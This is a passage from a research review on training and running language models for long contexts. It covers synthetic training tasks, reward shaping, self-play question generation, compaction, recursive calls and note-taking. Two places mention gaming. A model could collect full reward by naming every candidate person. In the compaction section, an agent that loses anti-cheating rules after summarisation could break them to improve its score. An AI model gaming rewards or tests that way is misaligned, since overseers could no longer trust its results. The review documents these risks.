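- Reasoning tasks turn a hard mathematics problem into a story and scatter its pieces through an unrelated text.

The reward was usually the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's answer. On questions comparing several people, a model could get the full reward by naming all of them, so another model graded those answers.

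Training on a mixture of tasks raised average scores across seven long-context benchmarks by 7.2 points for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, 3.2 for one with 8 billion and 6.4 for one with 30 billion. Training the 30-billion-parameter model on about as many examples of a single task, following a chain of codes to a hidden question, raised its average by only 2.8 points. That task's inputs were at most 16,000 tokens long, so the mixture's advantage may come partly from its longer inputs. The 30-billion-parameter model's largest gain, 10.8 points, was on a set of questions that draws on some of the same public datasets as the training data.

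Lv and colleagues used more real material. They collected 23,000 examples of nine kinds, mostly from real books, papers, legal cases and financial reports, and rewarded each kind differently. After training, the average score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 60.1 to 69.8. But suitable material for summaries and rankings was scarce, so there were only 120 examples of each. The reward for summaries measured how closely the wording matched a reference, which is a crude test of quality.

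### Credit for correct steps

A model can find nearly all the right facts in a long document and still get the answer wrong. Training that rewards only the final answer discourages every step of such an attempt, including the correct ones. *Incentivizing In-Depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls these attempts "almost-there" and tries to avoid penalizing their correct steps.

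They start by extracting facts from Wikipedia pages and linking them into a network, such as a player to a team and the team to a league. A path of 2 to 30 links through the network becomes a question, and the path itself is a record of the correct steps. During training, the model also writes one solution with this path in front of it, to serve as a reference. For step $j$ of attempt $i$, the advantage is

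$$A_{i,j} = A_i\,(1 - f_i\,v_{i,j}\,s_{i,j})$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the attempt failed and 0 if it succeeded, $v_{i,j}$ is 1 if a judge model considers the step valid and 0 otherwise, and $s_{i,j}$ measures how similar the step is in meaning to the reference. In a failed attempt with an advantage of −0.58, a valid step with a similarity of 0.9 gets only −0.058, while an invalid step gets the full −0.58. The method never rewards steps in a failed attempt, because that could encourage plausible reasoning that doesn't lead to the right answer.

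| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | FRAMES (combining Wikipedia articles) | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8 | 37.3 |
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions | 55.1 | 31.4 |
| Reward for the final answer | 60.9 | 42.1 |
| Credit for steps as well | 64.9 | 42.9 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on the synthetic questions, and rewarding intermediate steps added a smaller amount. Rewarding steps helped more for a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model on LongBench v2. The model scored 48.3 before this training, 44.5 after training that rewarded only the final answer, and 54.3 after training that also rewarded steps.

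Fine-tuning raised scores on FRAMES, which resembles the training questions, but lowered them on LongBench v2. Wu, Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning raised LongBench v2 scores, possibly because their documents and questions were much more varied.

### Questions that the model writes for itself

Yang and colleagues' method, SPELL, does without both human answers and a stronger teacher. One model plays three parts:

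1. As questioner, it reads a few documents and writes a question with an answer.
2. As responder, it tries the question eight times, with additional documents in the input as distractors.
3. As verifier, it judges eight times whether each response means the same as the questioner's answer, and the majority decides.

The questioner has an easier job than the responder because it sees fewer documents and can choose what to ask. Its reward depends on the responder's success rate, $\bar r$. If $\bar r$ is 0 or 1, the reward is zero, and otherwise it is

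$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\bar r - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{6}$$

The questioner earns 1 point for a question that the responder gets right four times out of eight, and 0.08 for one it gets right seven times. The questioner loses half a point for a question that the model can answer without the documents. It also receives the last three questions that the responder could solve, with their documents, and tries to write a harder one.

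The model could reward its own mistakes, so the responder also gets credit whenever its response contains the questioner's answer word for word. Examples that this rule can check help train the verifier to judge the rest. Removing the verifier lowered one model's average score by 3.2 points, and not training the questioner lowered it by 4.6.

SPELL improved all 12 models tested. It added 2.0 points to the score of a strong 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, while reinforcement learning on a fixed set of questions from DeepSeek-R1 added nothing. A fixed set can become too easy as a model improves, as PolicyLong also found with training documents.

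### Training at one length and testing at another

SPELL's training inputs were at most 16,000 tokens. The training raised Qwen2.5-14B's score by 14.4 points on tests with the same limit and by 15.0 points on tests with a 100,000-token limit. This is encouraging evidence that the skills carry over to longer inputs, although many of the test inputs may have been much shorter than 100,000 tokens. Lv and colleagues report that LoongRL, the source of the task with chains of codes, taught reasoning patterns at 16,000 tokens that carried over to 128,000.

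Longer training inputs can still help. When Peng and colleagues raised the maximum training input from 20,000 to 40,000 and then 60,000 tokens, scores rose each time on all three of their benchmarks, with the smallest gains on LongBench v2.

Other tasks transfer less well. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short versions of six tasks. The model on its own struggled with the longer versions. One possible reason is that other tasks need more steps as the input grows, whereas a question about three facts still needs only three. *No More Free Lunch*, discussed earlier, found a similar split between simple and complex tasks.

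### Recorded agent sessions

Records of AI agents at work resemble real use more than any of these tasks do. They contain tool outputs, mistakes and corrections, as well as the long-range dependencies described earlier. They could also fill a gap in public documents. Wu, Xiao and colleagues left out two CL-bench categories, workflow orchestration and operational procedures, because those consist mainly of agent-style records that are hard to find. Xu and colleagues mention one project, ACC, that turns long agent sessions into training data.

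The drawback is that a model trained on such records may copy the habits of the agent that produced them. The closest evidence comes from the three teachers that Wu, Xiao and colleagues compared on the same questions:

| Teacher | Teacher's CL-bench score | Student's score | Teacher's median reasoning, in tokens | Student's median reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |
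| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |

Each student learned to reason for about as long as its teacher, but the highest-scoring teacher, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student. Kimi-K3 scored higher than Qwen3.8-2.4T with about half as much reasoning, and its student learned to reason briefly without becoming as skilled. In one task, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour who helps install a doorbell and gruffly refuses to answer personal questions. When the user asked whether he had a spare screw at his house, Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens and overlooked the rule about personal questions. Qwen's student spent 408 tokens going through the rules and followed that one.

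Learning from a teacher model can also make a student model worse at tasks the training didn't target. The student model taught by GLM-5.2 fell from 59.4 to 50.2 on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation.

Later reinforcement learning removed some of these differences. The students of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-2.4T then scored 24.5 and 24.6 on CL-bench, but still differed on CL-bench Life, a related test further from the training data, where they scored 9.1 and 13.8. If agent sessions work the same way, a model trained on them could learn to hurry near its context limit because the agent did. Keeping only successful sessions wouldn't prevent this, because an agent can succeed despite a bad habit.

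### Which skills carry over

The evidence for transfer is strongest for finding a few relevant passages and combining them. Several kinds of synthetic training improved this skill on real documents. On financial reports, for example, Xu and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model rose from 41.1 to 51.6. The skill also seems useful to agents. When Xu and colleagues continued training a model already tuned for agent work, its scores rose by 4.8 points on GAIA, a test of practical research tasks, and by 7.0 on BrowseComp, which tests searching the web. Transfer was weaker when the real task required something the training lacked, such as rejecting near matches.

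Training did not much improve models' ability to search a whole network of links. On GraphWalks, the scores of Xu and colleagues' three models changed by 1.1, −1.3 and 1.8 points. Even training on chains of codes, which also involves following links, left the 4-billion-parameter model's score at 48.7. A chain has one next link at each step, whereas GraphWalks can require a model to follow many links at once without missing any. Training on exhaustive searches might help, but these datasets contained few or none.

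Researchers have largely not tested whether these skills carry over to summarizing very long material. Tests on real documents mostly require short answers, as the training tasks do, because a program or another model can check them. The transfer studies above also measured mainly ability, so they provide little evidence on whether safe conduct carries over to long conversations. *Modular Techniques for Synthetic Long-Context Data Generation in Language Model Training* (Subramanian and Verma, 2025) describes how to generate long support conversations in which the user may be confused or abusive and the assistant must stay polite. Researchers could use such data to test this. The training inputs in the transfer studies were also no longer than 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of the largest context windows in common use.

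## Can the problem be avoided by keeping contexts short?

Developers can also change the model's input instead of the model. The program that runs a model as an agent, called a harness, chooses the text for each call. It can replace a long history with a short summary, which is called compaction. It can also keep documents in files for the model to search, or split a text across several calls and combine the results. If each call then resembles the short inputs that are common in the training data, a shortage of long examples matters much less.

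### NVIDIA's test of short contexts

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested how far this can go. The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, compared three ways of handling an agent's history:

- Full history: every action and its result stay in the context until the task ends.
- Compaction at a threshold: when the context reaches a set length, such as 12,000 tokens, the model writes a handover note. A new context then starts with the original task and the note.
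- A fresh context after every action: the model reads the task and its notes, takes one action, sees the result and updates the notes. The harness discards everything else.

The main models were Claude Opus 4.5, with a 200,000-token window, and GPT 5.6 Sol, with a window of about a million tokens. Six of the 13 benchmarks require many actions. Two of these use real software bugs, and the other four cover command-line work, research in Wikipedia, customer service and other tool use. The remaining seven benchmarks have long inputs; three ask questions about real documents, and four are variations on the needle-in-a-haystack test.

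Keeping contexts short is attractive mainly because it lowers cost. On three open models, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token context window as with a 16,000-token one, because the same chips produced proportionally fewer tokens per second.

On the tasks that take many actions, compaction changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points for Opus and between −3.3 and +4.4 for GPT, depending on the benchmark and the threshold. But most of these tasks never produced a long context in the first place. For the five benchmarks with published lengths, this table compares the median full history with the effect of a 16,000-token limit:

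| Benchmark | Median full history, Opus / GPT | Change for Opus | Change for GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 32,000 / 18,000 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software bugs) | 31,000 / 21,000 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 27,000 / 17,000 | +1.1 | −2.2 |
| FRAMES (Wikipedia research) | 14,000 / 10,000 | −1.4 | −3.1 |
| BFCLv3 (use of tools) | 12,500 / 7,200 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

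Compaction at this limit usually lowered scores by a point or two. GPT's largest gain, 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, came with a limit of 48,000 tokens, but more than half of the runs at that limit never compacted anything, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

The results with a fresh context after every action are more surprising. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus scored 70.2% with fresh contexts and 70.0% with its full history, while GPT scored 82.4% and 84.4%, respectively. The median run never had more than about 8,000 tokens in context.

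The 16,000-token limit worked less well for open models, and all five that the researchers tested lost accuracy on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen 3.6 27B lost only 3.6 points, but Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because its output was so wordy that it made little progress between compactions.

The savings also depend on providers charging less for short contexts. At published prices, GPT's runs on SWE-bench Verified cost $168 with full histories and $203 with the 16,000-token limit. The limited runs cost more because the model wrote more tokens and reused fewer tokens that the provider had already processed.

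For long inputs, the harness saves each document as a file, and the model searches it and reads short passages. One task was to translate a sentence in Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a grammar about a million characters long. The model searched the grammar for a word from the sentence, then read 36 lines around a match.

Compared with putting the whole input into the context, this changed accuracy by −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus and by +1.0 to +30.9 points for GPT. The largest gains were on needle tests. Some of those inputs were 500,000 tokens or longer, too long for Opus's window. GPT's window could hold them and its gains were also large, so overflow doesn't fully explain the gains.

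On LOONG, a set of questions about financial reports, legal cases and scientific papers, Opus scored 70.1 when it had the full input and 80.2 when it searched. But it wrote about 3,400 tokens per question when it searched, compared with about 200 when it had the full input, so it may have gained as much from working in steps as from the shorter context. On LongBench v2, where Opus wrote about the same amount either way, its accuracy changed by only 0.4 points.

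Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out tasks that benefit from a long context, but they suggest that future models could have much smaller context windows. Their experiments don't test this, because both main models had long windows. A model trained only on short inputs might be worse at writing and using the notes.

### What a summary leaves out

Belcak and colleagues also describe a task on which compaction is bound to fail. An agent repeatedly tosses a coin with a tool and must later report the result of one particular toss. A note of limited size can't hold an unlimited number of results, so the agent will eventually lose one that it needs.

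*KVMem* (2026) argues that no summary is sure to contain everything later steps need unless its writer knows what those steps will require. Two different histories can lead to the same summary, and if a later question has a different answer for each, the model can't tell which answer is right.

Belcak and colleagues' remedy is to save every message in a file that the agent can search. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *ACM*, built a system of this kind. One tool replaces earlier messages with a summary and stores the originals under a label. Another has a separate model call read the originals under that label and answer a question. On 150 research questions from the BrowseComp-Plus test, Qwen3.5-9B scored 57.0% without these tools, 63.5% with them, and 72.7% after it was trained to decide when to use them.

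But an agent looks something up only if it has some sign that the thing exists. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) covers three frontier models on long research and programming tasks. For the two with million-token windows, the compaction threshold made no measurable difference to performance. But on ProgramBench, the first summary left out an average of about a third of the task's rules against cheating, and further summaries lost more. An agent has no reason to search for a rule it has lost, and if breaking that rule helps its score, the loss won't show up there. A harness can prevent this by repeating the original task in every context, as Belcak and colleagues' does, but constraints that come up during the work are harder to protect.

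The damage also depends on where an agent keeps its work. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took successful runs, compacted the history at different points and tested whether the agent could still finish. Compacting later led to worse results on search tasks and better results on coding tasks. One likely reason is that a coding agent's progress is in its files, which it can still read after compaction, while a search agent's findings may exist only in its history.

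### Splitting a text among several calls

Compaction and searching work best when the model can ignore most of the text, while recursive language models are meant for tasks where it can't. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the user's entire prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The model starts with only basic information, such as the prompt's length and opening words. It then writes code that inspects pieces of the prompt, calls a language model on them (in a loop if necessary), and stores the answers in other variables. The harness cuts off long printed output so that it can't fill the context.

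Their hardest test, OOLONG-Pairs, has questions whose answers depend on nearly every pair of entries in a list. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100, whether it read the whole list or used compaction. As a recursive model, it scored 58.0 with one level of calls and 76.0 when calls could make further calls, up to three levels deep. A recursive model can label the entries in small batches and use ordinary code to compare pairs. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model that made more programming errors, scored only 23.1 with one level of calls.

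Splitting a task also changes what a model can learn from its training data. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to work out nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One version kept the full record of its work in context, while the other solved each step in a new context. When the second version had to square 4, its context contained only that problem, and it returned 6, the last digit of 16.

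Both versions were nearly perfect on records of up to 595 tokens, the longest in training. On records 1.5 to 2 times that length, the version with the full record got 14.2% of answers right, and the version with separate contexts got 99.6%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts that a model can learn from the full record. For example, the result of an inner step might happen to equal the final answer throughout the training data, so the model learns to copy it. A model that can't see the inner result can't learn this shortcut. Yang and colleagues prove that if a model sees only the current subproblem and solved it correctly in training, it will also solve it inside any larger problem. The guarantee doesn't cover subproblems that were absent from training.

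Eltahir, Obayd and colleagues (2026), in *Periscope*, use a fixed pattern of short reads, so the model doesn't have to plan the split. A 200,000-token text makes 400 chunks of 500 tokens, which they arrange in a grid of 20 rows and 20 columns:

1. The model reads each row, a continuous stretch of 10,000 tokens.
2. It reads each column, which contains every twentieth chunk and so samples the whole text.
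3. For each read, the method scores every possible answer by how much more probable the model finds it than the reply that there is no evidence.
4. Each chunk gets a score from its row and column.
5. The model reads the 20 highest-scoring chunks together and answers.

If row $i$ gives answer $y$ a score of $L_i(y)$ and column $j$ gives it $S_j(y)$, the score of the chunk where they cross is

$$M_{ij} = \max_y \left(L_i(y) + S_j(y)\right)$$

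With Periscope, Qwen3.5-4B got 41.9% of LongBench v2 questions right from a final read of about 9,000 tokens. That matched its best score from reading the text directly, with a 131,000-token window. When it read directly with a million-token window, it got 39.2%, although nearly all the texts then fitted. The larger Qwen3.5-27B scored higher reading directly (55.9%) than with Periscope (52.7%). Periscope also needs a fixed list of possible answers, and it does worse when the evidence is spread across several documents.

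### The case for long windows

Chen Zhang defends million-token windows because they reduce how often an agent has to summarise. A four-hour session may fit into a million tokens, while a 128,000-token window would force a summary every half hour, or eight in all. If each summary kept 95% of what later steps need, and the losses were independent, 66% would remain after eight. The reasons for a decision are especially easy to lose, because they often exist only in the context. Saving old messages elsewhere helps only partly, because the model can look for missing information only if something in its context indicates that it is missing.

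Zhang's examples are sessions that succeeded with a long window, including one in which MiMo-V2.5-Pro built a video editor over 11.5 hours with 1,868 tool calls. They don't show that the model would have failed with shorter contexts. Belcak and colleagues' results don't refute Zhang either, because their median histories were no longer than 32,000 tokens and few runs went through eight compactions.

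Another argument for long windows is that some answers depend on the whole input. An agent can't find the most common complaint in a thousand letters by searching for a few of them. Recursive calls can handle this case, because a model can classify each letter separately. They work less well when the parts make sense only together. For example, chapter 30 of a novel may reveal that a character's remark in chapter 3 was a lie, and a call that reads only chapter 3 can't identify the remark as worth reporting.

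Results on questions about books give some support for using long windows. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, a large open model, answered 74.3% of questions correctly with the whole book in context and 69.3% when it had to search the book with a small window. Searching cost about a third as much.

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes combining long contexts with summaries. A model would do each task in a long context, then write short memories, which stay in every later context, and detailed documentation, which it can look up on disk. In the essay's example, a model with a million-token window reserves half for the current task and half for memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill the memory half in 50 days. By then a newer model might be available to compress the memories.

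Zhang also wants both, but values a long window mainly because it postpones summarising. The essay's author relies on summaries to carry lessons from one task to the next. If the author is right, a model could do most of its learning on the job by keeping good notes. The author accepts that notes would give a model information without making it more intelligent, so this wouldn't satisfy the sceptics who think that learning a whole new field requires changing a model's parameters.

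### Learning what to save and where to look

Ordinary text hardly teaches a model to write useful notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that the model has to judge which parts of what it knows come from the current context, and how a fresh copy of itself will understand a note. Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries made poor handover notes because they gave too much weight to whatever came up often. The best notes contained the task almost word for word, the agent's current plan and next steps, and only the facts relevant to the remaining work.

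Some strong models don't take notes even when they have a tool for it. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues described a note-taking tool in the instructions for their questions about books. GPT-5.5 never used it on a test set of 337 questions. In 12,000 trial runs, GLM-5.3 never produced notes that met the researchers' rules for frequency and variety.

They then trained Qwen3-8B to take notes. GLM-5.3 answered questions about books, then went back over runs that had mostly succeeded and inserted notes on its findings, its mistakes and what to do next. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 of these runs, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and well-placed notes. With at most 20,000 tokens in context, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on books of up to 2.5 million tokens rose from 36.9% to 67.8%. On NovelQA, a benchmark they left out of the training, it rose from 39.8% to 64.9%.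 In a slightly simpler setup, reinforcement learning alone reached 57.5%, compared with 66.3% when fine-tuning on the notes came first.

A model also has to learn when to compact. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes problems with two common rules that harnesses use. Compacting only when the context is nearly full leaves the agent working with outdated and mistaken text for many steps. Compacting at fixed intervals may interrupt a subtask and discard information the agent still needs.

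Reinforcement learning could teach both skills, but a reward at the end of a task gives little guidance about any one summary. *RECAP* (2026) explains that the effect of a compaction depends on all the actions and further compactions that follow. The signal still seems useful, since in *CompactionRL* (2026), training the model's summaries as well as its actions led it to keep more of the details it needed to continue.

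Models also need training to split tasks. After the training on six short tasks described earlier, the recursive models in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* could do versions 2 to 64 times as long, because each call still received a familiar kind of input. On eight harder benchmarks, this training raised the average score of Qwen3.8-27B only from 46.1 to 48.5. Fine-tuning on synthetic tasks designed to need the same ways of splitting raised it to 58.5. The share of runs in which the model passed any work to another call rose from 43% to 97%.

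Short contexts therefore seem to change what training has to cover more than they solve the coverage problem. Training no longer has to include long inputs of every kind, but it has to include the main ways of dividing a task and the main kinds of information worth saving. These are probably far fewer, and the examples can be much easier to produce than full-length ones. For some of the synthetic tasks, the researchers replaced the calls to other models with prepared answers, so the model could practise splitting a task without anyone running all of its parts. Note-taking is harder to practise this way, because an important omission may only become clear after hours of further work.
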